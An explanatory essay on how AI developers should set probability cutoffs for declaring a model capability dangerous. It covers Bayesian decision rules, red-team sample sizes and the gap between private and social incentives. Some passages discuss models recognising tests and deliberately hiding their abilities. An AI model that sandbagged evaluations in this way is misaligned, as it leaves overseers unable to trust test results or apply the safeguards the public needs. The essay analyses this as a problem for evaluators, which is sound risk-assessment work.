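# Private and socially optimal cutoffs for declaring an AI capability dangerous

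## What it means to designate an AI capability as dangerous

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The company then has to decide whether to treat a model as having such an ability. A decision to do so is called a *designation*, and it leads to stronger safeguards, restricted access or a halt.

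Test scores and expert opinion rarely settle whether a model has a dangerous capability; they only make it more or less probable. The developer therefore needs a *cutoff*, written or not: the probability at or above which it designates the capability as dangerous. A low cutoff will burden many harmless models with safeguards, while a high one will let some dangerous models through. Where the cutoff should be depends on how bad each mistake is and whose losses are counted, since people outside the company bear part of the loss from either mistake.

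### From threat model to safeguards

One example is the procedure in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which has two ratings, High and Critical. Version 2 dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was coming, but both ratings were still in use after the summer. In November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI rated a new model Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

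Designating a capability as dangerous begins with a threat model, an account of how somebody could use an AI model to cause a disaster. For a biological attack, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The developer asks where would-be attackers fail today and whether a model could help them get past that point.

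A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a capability counts as dangerous, and it is derived from the threat model. OpenAI has thresholds at two levels, High and Critical, in three categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could open unprecedented pathways. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

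The next step is testing, which introduces most of the doubt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists reasons why a test score can mislead. Evaluators may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. Small changes in a prompt can shift the results. Test performance is also an uncertain predictor of success at real tasks, which have vague goals and complicated settings. More realistic tests are slow and expensive, especially when they need many qualified participants.

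A person therefore has to judge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision. New data can reopen the assessment.

A High designation requires safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one requires them during development. A forum commentary on version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, breaks down the High requirements by category. All three categories require security controls. Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities also require safeguards against misuse once outsiders can use the model. Cyber capabilities probably also require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour during large-scale internal use. Safeguards can require extra computing power; Constantin puts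 the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who argue about "the threshold" for dangerous AI may mean any of three things. The first is how severe a harm must be to count, which legislators have also tried to define. The second is how capable a model must be, which is the capability threshold. The third is how sure one must be that the model is that capable before declaring it so, which is the cutoff.

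Suppose a developer counts a biological attack as severe if it would kill at least 1,000 people. It sets the capability threshold at substantial help to a novice in making a weapon, and the cutoff for declaring the capability dangerous at 5%. Before testing, it estimates from earlier models of similar size that its new model has a 10% chance of having the capability. Its test flags 80% of models that have the capability and wrongly flags 20% of models that lack it.

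Suppose that, of a hundred models like this one, ten have the capability and eight of those set off the alarm. Of the ninety that lack it, eighteen also set off the alarm. The chance that a model that sets off the alarm has the capability is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31%. This is the *posterior probability*, the probability one should give a claim after taking the evidence into account. The developer's starting figure of 10% is the *prior probability*. If the test had raised no alarm, the posterior would have been 2 in 74, just under 3%, and the developer could have released the model without a designation. A clean result is weaker evidence if the testers worked with poor tools. If the test catches only 40% of capable models, the posterior after a clean result is 6 in 78, or nearly 8%. That is above the cutoff, so the developer would have to designate the model even though it passed the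 test.

If the developer raises the cutoff from 5% to 50%, a model that the better test flagged goes out without a designation, although nobody has changed their mind about which attacks are severe, what sort of help is dangerous or what the test showed. If the developer instead keeps the cutoff at 5% and raises the capability threshold from helping novices to helping experts design something new, the posterior falls, perhaps to 2%, because it is now the probability of a stronger claim. If the developer raises only the severity line, to 100,000 deaths, the novice threshold and the 5% cutoff do not change. The developer may well want to revisit the capability threshold then, because novices would seldom manage an attack so large, but that would be a separate decision.

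Similar changes happen in real cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, which change how capable a model must be to meet them. In OpenAI's case, the posterior changed instead. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, more evidence had raised the posterior, and OpenAI believed that Astra had reached that level.

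Safety margins blur the distinction between the level of ability that counts as dangerous and the standard of proof for deciding that a model has reached it. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, the company could deploy a model with its lower standard of safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Such a margin is defined in terms of ability, but the usual reason for having one is doubt about the measurement. A developer that acts on a test score well short of the dangerous level is in effect designating at a lower probability. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, new in April 2026, instead add a lower threshold of ability without changing the standard of proof. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they start a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation when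 risks become significant but have not yet reached a Critical Capability Level.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a proxy for danger, and a company or regulator might prefer to limit the danger directly. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a *risk threshold*, which sets the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI company might decide that none of its models may raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a set number of percentage points.

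The cutoff applies to the probability that the model has the capability. A risk threshold concerns the probability of harm, which depends on attackers, defences and access as well as on the model. A developer can be 95% sure that its model would help a novice make a weapon and still think an attack improbable, because few novices want to make one.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies first set a risk threshold, then trace the paths from a model's abilities to harm and identify the ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That ability becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on when making decisions about a model. They argue that the risk threshold should inform the capability threshold but not determine it, mainly because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know their models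 while governments know more about malicious actors. A company under a strict rule would also have a strong incentive to produce low estimates. So a company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the estimates, because it has good reasons to distrust them or because the capability brings substantial benefits.

This latitude is sensible given the state of the estimates, but it is also where a company can most easily favor its own interests. Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators define risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives.

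Their treatment of error is less satisfactory. They say that anyone who fears missed harms more than false alarms should set a lower risk threshold as a margin of safety, with a larger margin for more consequential and irreversible harms. This works, but it mixes a judgement about how much proof to require into a number that is supposed to describe acceptable danger. Two people who differ only in how much proof they want will then appear to differ about how much danger they would accept. Setting a separate cutoff for proof avoids this confusion.

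Two years later, practice had not moved far in the direction they wanted. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies still decide mostly by capability thresholds, which capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that affect its likelihood. Companies also use these thresholds differently. At Meta, crossing one can lead to outcomes such as stopping development, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI each successive threshold brings particular safety and security standards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin for assessment errors, later capability gains and failed safeguards, but companies often leave it out. Outsiders have trouble understanding the risks and the reasons for a company's choices.

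Ziosi and colleagues also question whether a cutoff should be calculated at all. They write that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify. This is a fair warning against false precision, but developers still have to choose. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already make such trade-offs implicitly whenever they develop or deploy a model. Companies set standards of proof implicitly too. If a company consistently designates a capability as dangerous when the probability that it is dangerous is 40%, but not when it is 10%, its cutoff lies somewhere in between, and one can ask what the company must believe about the two kinds of error for that cutoff to make sense.

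### The two errors and who pays for them

Ability comes in degrees, but a capability threshold divides the scale in two, so that a model either has the capability or lacks it. The developer either designates or does not. That makes four outcomes:

| | Developer designates | Developer does not designate |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability present** | Correct designation: safeguards cover a model that needs them | *Missed capability* (false negative): a dangerous model goes without the safeguards |
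| **Capability absent** | *Over-designation* (false positive): safeguards and restrictions burden a harmless model | Correct release: users get a harmless model without needless restrictions |

When a developer misses a dangerous capability, it may face lawsuits, lose customers or have to withdraw the model. Its users can suffer too, for instance if an intruder uses the model against the firms that rely on it. But in an epidemic or an attack on a power grid, most victims would be third parties who never bought or used the product. Many could be foreigners, since, as Koessler and colleagues note, frontier companies provide their services globally and harm may occur anywhere in the world. Future generations would also lose by inheriting a poorer or more dangerous world or, in the worst case, by never being born. However, not all of this harm can be attributed to the missed designation, because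 safeguards would not stop every attack and an attacker may be able to use another model. The net loss from the error is the harm that a designation would have averted, minus the cost of the safeguards.

Over-designation causes less visible harm. The developer pays for safeguards against a danger that does not exist and loses revenue by restricting access. Users lose the model's help, as when a biologist's requests are refused or a security team lacks a tool that would have found vulnerabilities in its own systems. Third parties lose indirectly, including patients whose treatments arrive later and customers of the firm whose software stays unpatched. Some of the users and patients live in other countries, and future generations inherit slightly less knowledge than they might have. Few of these people will know they lost anything, since nobody can observe what the restricted model would have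 achieved.

Economists call a harm or benefit of a decision an *externality* when it falls on people other than the one who decides. Koessler and colleagues apply the word to the public-safety risks of frontier AI, but wrongly designating a capability as dangerous has externalities too. Harm to others that the developer doesn't bear inclines it to demand too much proof before it designates, while benefits to others that it doesn't collect incline it to designate too readily, because it loses little by restricting the model. These uncollected benefits may be large. Koessler and colleagues point out that fundamental scientific advances, among other gains to society, may not show up in a company's revenue. Whether a company's cutoff is too high or too low for everyone else depends on how much of each loss falls on the company.

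## The probability at which designation minimises expected loss

A developer can compare the two errors by weighting the loss from each by its probability. Let p be the probability that the capability is present. Let H be the expected harm of a miss, minus what the safeguards would have cost, and let L be the loss from over-designation. H and L include everyone's losses, so a developer that counts only its own share of each may choose a different cutoff.

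If the developer does not designate, it errs only when the capability is present, so its expected loss is pH. If it designates, it errs only when the capability is absent, and its expected loss is (1 − p)L. Designating is therefore at least as good as not designating when

pH ≥ (1 − p)L

Adding pL to both sides gives p(L + H) ≥ L, and dividing by L + H gives the cutoff:

p ≥ L/(L + H) = 1/(1 + R)

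Here R is the cost ratio, H/L. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Designation minimises expected loss when the odds, p/(1 − p), are at least 1/R.

Suppose H is $50bn and L is $1bn. The cutoff is then 1/51, or 1.96%. If evaluators put the probability that the capability is dangerous at 5%, the expected cost is $2.5bn without designation and $0.95bn with it, so the developer should designate even though the capability is probably harmless. At 1%, the expected cost is $0.5bn without designation and $0.99bn with it, so the developer should not designate. A developer that designated only when the probability exceeded 50% would be treating the two errors as equally costly.

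H is easy to overstate because it is the difference between two outcomes. Suppose a model with the capability would cause $60bn of expected harm without safeguards and $9bn with them, and designation costs $1bn whether or not the model has the capability. The total expected loss from a dangerous model is then $60bn without designation and $10bn with it, so H is $50bn. H excludes the remaining $9bn of harm because designation would not prevent it.

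### The rule in statistics and medicine

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general theory in the 1940s. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) counted both the losses from wrong decisions and the cost of the experiments that inform them. He defined a Bayes solution as a procedure that minimises average risk, weighting the risk in each possible state of the world by that state's prior probability. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) had already shown that, under weak conditions, for any other procedure there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no greater in any state. A developer that refuses to name a prior could therefore do at least as well by using some prior, though the theorem does not identify which one.

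Doctors have a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a treatment threshold for such cases. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) writes it as 1/(1 + net benefit/net harm), where net benefit is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment and net harm is the harm it does to a patient without the disease. The same formula gives the cutoff for designation if we replace treatment with safeguards.

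Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, derive the same threshold from Bayesian decision theory. They think doctors rarely use it because it requires them to quantify all the losses in advance, so they suggest starting from the probability instead. In their example, a patient has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Since 0.94/0.06 is about 16, antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her is at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge that it is not, without putting a number on either error. Likewise, a developer whose evaluators put the probability at 5% does not have to settle on $50bn, but only has to judge whether a miss is at least 19 times as bad as an over-designation.

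Other fields use the same comparison. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applied it to machine classification, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to donated kidneys. In the kidney case, wrongly taking an organ out of the normal allocation sequence is treated as half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, so the cutoff for keeping it in is two-thirds. The formula can therefore yield a high cutoff, and the cutoff for dangerous AI capabilities is low only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

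### How test results move the probability

Bayes' rule is also simplest in odds. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the test result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. The test in the earlier example flags 80% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4 when it flags a model and 1/4 when it does not. The 10% prior is odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9 if the model is flagged and 1 to 36 if it is not. These odds correspond to the same probabilities as before, 31% and just under 3%.

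Both posteriors are above the 1.96% cutoff implied by H = $50bn and L = $1bn, so the developer should designate whatever this test shows and has no reason to run it. A single clean result would change the decision only if its likelihood ratio were 0.18 or less, which would lower the odds from 1:9 to 1:50 or below. Two clean results from independent tests of this quality would also change the decision, since they lower the odds to 1:144, a probability of 0.7%.

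### How many clean trials are enough

Kaur's preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026) converts this requirement into a sample size. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate, such as once in 100 prompts, with the hypothesis that it does so at an acceptable rate, set at half the unacceptable one in the paper's main figures. Each harmless answer is slight evidence for the acceptable rate. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, each harmless answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.995, and n harmless answers have a combined ratio of (0.99/0.995)^n.

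The developer can leave the model undesignated once the posterior odds fall to 1/R. The likelihood ratio of the whole clean run must therefore be no higher than

1/(R × prior odds)

Kaur's example has a cost ratio of 100 and even prior odds, so the ratio has to fall to 0.01. The number of clean trials this takes depends on how often an unacceptable model would produce something harmful:

| Unacceptable harm rate | Clean trials needed |
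|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur audited has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520. Such suites can be informative about common harms but are far too small for rare ones. Running 458 clean trials is enough to cut the odds of danger by a factor of ten if the harm occurs at a rate of 1 in 100.

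The number of trials needed depends much more on how often a dangerous model would produce harmful output under testing than on the cost ratio, R. If that rate falls tenfold, the developer needs ten times as many trials. A tenfold rise in the cost of a miss, say from $50bn to $500bn, has a much smaller effect, since raising R from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of trials only from 915 to 1,372. The number also depends on the rate of harmful output that Kaur treats as acceptable. If an acceptable model produced none at all, about half as many trials would be enough.

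Better attacks can replace many prompts. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so one failure would be enough for the developer above with its 10% prior, and three independent failures would be enough in Kaur's example. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure has a likelihood ratio of only 2/3, so a high success rate is a poor measure of a test. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against dangerous models, the developer also needs to try it on a model that certainly has the capability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the result.

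All these figures assume that the trials are roughly independent, but often they are not. Test authors write many prompts from the same few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will tend to refuse others from the same template. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1 within families, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample to about 29% of the nominal one, so 9,204 independent trials would take more than 31,000 prompts. Repeating a prompt doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times and found no failures for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while several prompts failed all three times. Similarly, a campaign in which an expert adapts each probe to the last reply counts as one trial, however many probes it contains.

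Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem because extra trials cannot correct for it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and hide its ability. A dangerous model then has at least a 20% chance of producing a clean run, so the run's likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.2. The developer with a 10% prior needs a ratio of 0.18 or lower, so no number of clean trials will be enough. In Kaur's example, a 1% chance of concealment would have the same effect.

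One reply is to rely less on measuring the capability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case in which monitoring examines the code that an AI agent actually writes, and physical safeguards work regardless of the agent's ability. Safeguards like these cost money on every model, but they lower H because they leave less harm for a designation to avert.

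### The premises

This analysis assumes that an AI model either has the dangerous capability or lacks it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) instead treats danger as a scale, on which tests establish only the highest level that an AI system has demonstrated. The system's actual level may be higher, so evaluators may not notice that it has crossed a threshold until some time afterwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's response to this problem, which is to set "alert thresholds" that give warning if a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment.

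The formula still works on a graded scale if H is the average over all the levels above the capability threshold and L the average over all those below it. But these averages vary between models, so a single cutoff for all of them is only an approximation. Two models may each have a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, but the first would exceed it by a little and the second by a lot. If H is $5bn for the first, its cutoff is 1 in 6 and the developer should not designate it. If H is $50bn for the second, the developer should designate it.

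Here p is the probability that the capability is present, and H already includes the chance that attackers would use it. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that doctors double count when they define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose a capability has a 5% chance of being present, attackers would use it with a probability of 10%, and designation would avert a net $500bn if they did. H is then 10% of $500bn, or $50bn. If the developer also multiplies p by the chance of an attack, it will compare 0.5% of $50bn, or $0.25bn, with a loss of nearly $1bn, and wrongly leave the model undesignated. The correct figure is 5% of $50bn, or $2.5bn, which exceeds that loss.

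In practice, safeguards may avert only part of the harm. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extends the medical threshold to treatments that sometimes fail. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, the threshold doubles when the treatment is half as effective. The cutoff here also roughly doubles, from 1.96% to 3.9%, if safeguards avert $25.5bn of the $60bn harm instead of $51bn, because H falls to $24.5bn.

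When safeguards are worse, the capability must be more likely before they are worth applying. This seems perverse because it justifies more risk-taking, but the developer has other options, such as halting, and worse safeguards make halting preferable at a lower probability. Suppose that halting costs $5bn in all and prevents the entire harm. With the better safeguards, which leave $9bn of harm, halting is preferable only if the capability is at least 44% likely. With the worse ones, which leave $34.5bn, it is preferable from about 12%.

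**The developer must decide now.** Usually it can test further instead. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gives two probability thresholds for this choice. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, treat without testing above the upper one, and test and act on the result in between. For the AI test that is right 80% of the time, the thresholds are about 0.75% and 6.5% if running it and delaying release costs $100m. At a probability of 5%, the test lowers the expected loss from $0.95bn to $0.79bn, including its own cost. A perfect test at the same cost would be worth running between 0.2% and 90%.

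Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied the general case, in which at each stage a decision-maker can either stop and act or pay for another observation. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, advise regulators to take a similar approach. Evaluators would start with cheap tests that make the task artificially easy, because a model that clearly fails those is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They would run realistic, expensive tests only if the cheap ones were inconclusive or suggested a higher risk.

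The option to test further also favours designating the capability provisionally while testing continues, at least when a release would be irreversible. A company can lift a designation after a month and lose only a month's revenue, but it cannot recall a model whose weights anyone can download. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can add safeguards later, and weaker still if provisional designations tend to become permanent.

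Two competent evaluators may start from very different prior probabilities, and the likelihood ratios are no more certain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers considered publishing numerical likelihood ratios but decided against it because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They instead graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. People may also err in a consistent direction. Nixon and colleagues cite a study of 553 medical practitioners who widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test.

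A disagreement about the probability matters only if it changes the decision. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which studies how to combine differing probability estimates, makes the same point about reviewing answers that may be faulty, where a wrong probability does harm only if it leads to the wrong action. With a cutoff of 1.96%, evaluators who say 5% and 40% can leave their dispute unresolved, because both estimates favour designation. If they say 1% and 5%, they need to resolve it, because the cutoff lies between their estimates. If the truth is 1% and the developer believes 5%, it loses $0.49bn in expectation by designating. If the truth is 5% and it believes 1%, it loses $1.55bn in expectation by not designating. The second error is more expensive, which gives the developer some reason to lean towards the higher estimate when it cannot tell which is right.

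### Minimax and fixed error rates

A decision-maker who rejects priors can use *minimax*, which Wald's 1950 book also covers, and choose the procedure whose worst expected loss is smallest. The developer's worst case is a loss of $50bn if it doesn't designate and $1bn if it does, so if it must choose one or the other, it should designate. Following the 80% test does not help, because the test misses a fifth of capable models and so has a worst expected loss of $10bn.

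Minimax is defensible when nobody can say anything about the probability, but developers usually know something about it. Under a strict minimax rule, they would designate even a spelling checker as dangerous, because its worst case is also smaller with safeguards than without. Only evidence that made them nearly certain it was safe would change that. The Bayesian rule has a related weakness when the possible harm has no upper limit, because the cutoff then falls towards zero.

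Scientists more often fix an error rate. In the approach of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, they set the highest tolerable rate of false positives, often 5%, and then look for the test that misses the fewest true cases. This appeals to regulators because they can check error rates on reference models without deciding whose prior is right or estimating the loss from an epidemic.

The same error rates can justify opposite decisions, depending on the prior probability that the model is capable. Take a test that wrongly flags 5% of incapable models and catches 80% of capable ones. If the prior is 10%, a model that passes still has a 2.3% probability of being capable, and the developer should designate it. If the prior is 0.1%, a model that fails has only a 1.6% probability of being capable, and the developer should not designate it.

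Under both approaches, the best test is to designate when the likelihood ratio is high enough. Neyman and Pearson set the required ratio by the false positive rate, while the Bayesian sets it at 1/(R × prior odds). A regulator could therefore publish a fixed false positive rate, as long as it first worked out which cost ratio and prior would justify that rate, and revised it for models much more likely to be dangerous.

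## How the developer's cutoff departs from society's

The cutoff of 1.96% weighs everybody's losses, but a company may weigh only its own. Let a be the fraction of H, the harm of a miss, that falls on the developer, and let b be the fraction of L, the loss from over-designation, that does. The developer expects to lose p × aH if it does not designate and (1 − p) × bL if it does. It therefore designates when

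p ≥ bL/(bL + aH)

This is the *private cutoff*, and the earlier one, L/(L + H), is the *social cutoff*. In odds, the private cutoff is bL/aH and the social one is L/H, so

private odds = (b/a) × social odds

Only the ratio of the two shares, a and b, matters. A developer that bore 1% of each loss would choose society's cutoff, even though it ignored 99% of the consequences. The developer demands too much proof and designates too slowly if b is larger than a, and designates too quickly if a is larger.

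Suppose the developer bears 10% of the harm of a miss and 60% of the loss from over-designation. With H at $50bn and L at $1bn, a miss costs it $5bn and an over-designation costs it $0.6bn. Its cutoff is therefore 0.6/5.6, or 10.7%. This is equivalent to odds of 0.12, six times society's 0.02.

If the evaluators put the probability at 5%, the developer expects to lose $0.25bn without the designation and $0.57bn with it, so it declines to designate and saves $0.32bn in expectation. Everyone else expects to lose $2.25bn without the designation and $0.38bn with it, so the developer's decision leaves them $1.87bn worse off. The net expected loss to society is $1.55bn.

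The share a can be much smaller than the developer's share of the damage, because H is net of the cost of safeguards. In the earlier example, safeguards averted $51bn of harm and cost $1bn. If the developer pays 60% of that cost, its $5bn stake is $5.6bn of averted harm less $0.6bn of expense, so it bears about 11% of the harm. If it bore 1.2% instead, designating a model that certainly had the capability would save it about $0.6bn and cost it $0.6bn, so its cutoff would be 100%. With any smaller share of the harm, it would not designate the model even if it were certain the model had the capability.

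### The region between the cutoffs

The difference in incentives does damage only when the probability is between 1.96% and 10.7%. Below that range neither the developer nor society wants a designation, and above it both do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find the same pattern in a model of a monopolist that decides whether to release an algorithm. The monopolist counts only its own exposure to the harm, while a social planner counts the whole population's. In the long run they make the same decision when the expected harm is low or high, but in an intermediate range the monopolist releases the algorithm and the planner would not.

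Between the social cutoff and the developer's cutoff, failing to designate costs society (H + L) times the difference between p and the social cutoff. This loss grows with p until the developer starts to designate and the loss disappears. In the running case, it is zero at the social cutoff of 1.96%, $1.55bn at 5%, and nearly $4.5bn just below the developer's cutoff of 10.7%.

How often the developer and society disagree depends on the tests. With the test that is right 80% of the time and a 10% prior, an alarm raises the probability to 31%, and both want a designation. A clean result, which occurs 74% of the time, lowers the probability to 2.7%. The developer then releases the model without safeguards, at an expected cost to society of $0.38bn, so the average loss per model is $0.28bn. With a 1% prior, they disagree after an alarm instead. The alarm raises the probability only to 3.9%, so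 the developer disregards it. This happens with about a fifth of such models and costs society nearly $1bn each time.

A test that is right 99% of the time would remove the problem for the model with the 10% prior. The probability after the test would be either 92% or 0.1%, and in both cases a developer with the same incentives would make the socially correct decision, so more accurate tests can partly substitute for better incentives.

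The developer also chooses how much to test. At a probability of 5%, a perfect test is worth at most $0.25bn to the developer, since that is its entire expected loss from leaving the model undesignated. The same test is worth $0.95bn to society. As a falls, the developer has less reason to test. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that deploy AI agents. It uses the term "priced liability wedge" for the degree to which unverified risks affect a firm's profits. As that wedge approaches zero, spending on verification collapses towards the minimum feasible level.

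Real tests can leave developers unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. "Could not rule out" could mean a probability of 3% or 30%, so we cannot tell how many of these results fell between the private and social cutoffs. The companies added safeguards, which suggests that the results exceeded whatever cutoffs they were using. The results of most concern to society would be those on which a company did not act, but the public is less likely to learn of them. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder for testing to lower the estimated probability of danger enough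 to satisfy everybody.

A developer may also fail to designate because it is optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers expect less harm than the rest of society does, in addition to bearing only part of it. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 15% but the developer believes it is 8%. The developer will not designate, because 8% is below its own cutoff, although 15% is above it. Correcting its incentives would lead it to designate, since 8% is above the social cutoff, but a developer that believed the probability was 1% would not designate even with perfect incentives.

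### The gap measured in tests

In Kaur's example, society's cutoff in odds is one-sixth of the developer's, but reaching it takes less than twice as much testing. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100 and even prior odds, the developer requires the odds to fall to 0.12, which takes 421 clean trials, while society requires them to fall to 0.02, which takes 777.

The gap shrinks because each clean trial multiplies the odds by the same 0.99/0.995, so the number of trials grows with the logarithm of the reduction required. The extra testing that society wants is

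ln(b/a)/ln(0.995/0.99)

or about 356 trials when b/a is 6. Neither the prior nor the sizes of H and L affect this number, provided that the developer would have needed some testing in the first place. If it bore only 1% of the harm, its cutoff would be 54.5%, and at even odds it would release the model without any test.

AdvBench has 520 prompts, more than the developer requires but fewer than society does. If the prompts were independent and the model passed them all, the probability of danger would be 6.8%. That would be low enough for the developer to stop testing, but society would lose about $2.5bn in expectation if the model were then released undesignated. Another 257 clean trials would meet both requirements, and for a harm this common they would cost very little compared with $2.5bn. The extra testing is more of a burden for rarer harms. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 1,000, the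 developer needs 4,238 clean trials and society needs 7,819.

Extra trials cannot always close the gap if a dangerous model may be hiding its ability. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of doing so, and an acceptable model never produces harmful output, a clean run can reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 20 at most. If the odds start even, 260 clean trials lower them to the developer's cutoff of 0.12, but no number of trials can lower them to society's cutoff of 0.02, so the two would continue to disagree however many more tests the model passed.

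### Who loses when a harmless model is restricted

So far the developer has been too slow to declare a capability dangerous because b was set at 0.6 and a at 0.1. In economic models of AI, private choices usually depart from the social optimum in the same direction. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), part of the damage from a security breach falls on people outside the firm that deploys the AI, and the firm never deploys less than is socially optimal. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the monopolist charges users the full value of the product to them, so it loses that full value when it withholds the product. That amounts to setting b at 1, and with a at 0.1 the private cutoff would be 16.7%.

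Few companies can charge users everything a product is worth to them. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, cite his estimate and find a similar pattern in AI. They asked representative samples of American adults who use AI tools whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the March 2026 answers, they estimated an average value of $124.50 a month per user, or $172bn a year for the country. The estimate for July 2025 was $116bn, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's web page *What is generative AI worth?* gives an updated figure of $183bn for July 2026.

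However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that these tools earned about $14.2bn from consumers worldwide in 2025. Even if all of that had come from Americans, the companies would have collected roughly 11% of the combined value using the 2025 estimate of users' gains, or 8% using the March 2026 estimate. If b were 0.11 and a were 0.1, the developer's cutoff would be 2.2%, close to society's. If b were 0.03, as Nordhaus's figure suggests, the developer's cutoff would be 0.6%, and it would be better for society if the developer waited for stronger evidence.

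The table gives the private cutoff for several values of b, with H at $50bn and L at $1bn. The social cutoff is 1.96% throughout.

| Developer's share of L (b) | Private cutoff if a = 0.1 | Private cutoff if a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.7% | 54.5% |
| 0.3 | 5.7% | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.96% | 16.7% |
| 0.03 | 0.6% | 5.7% |

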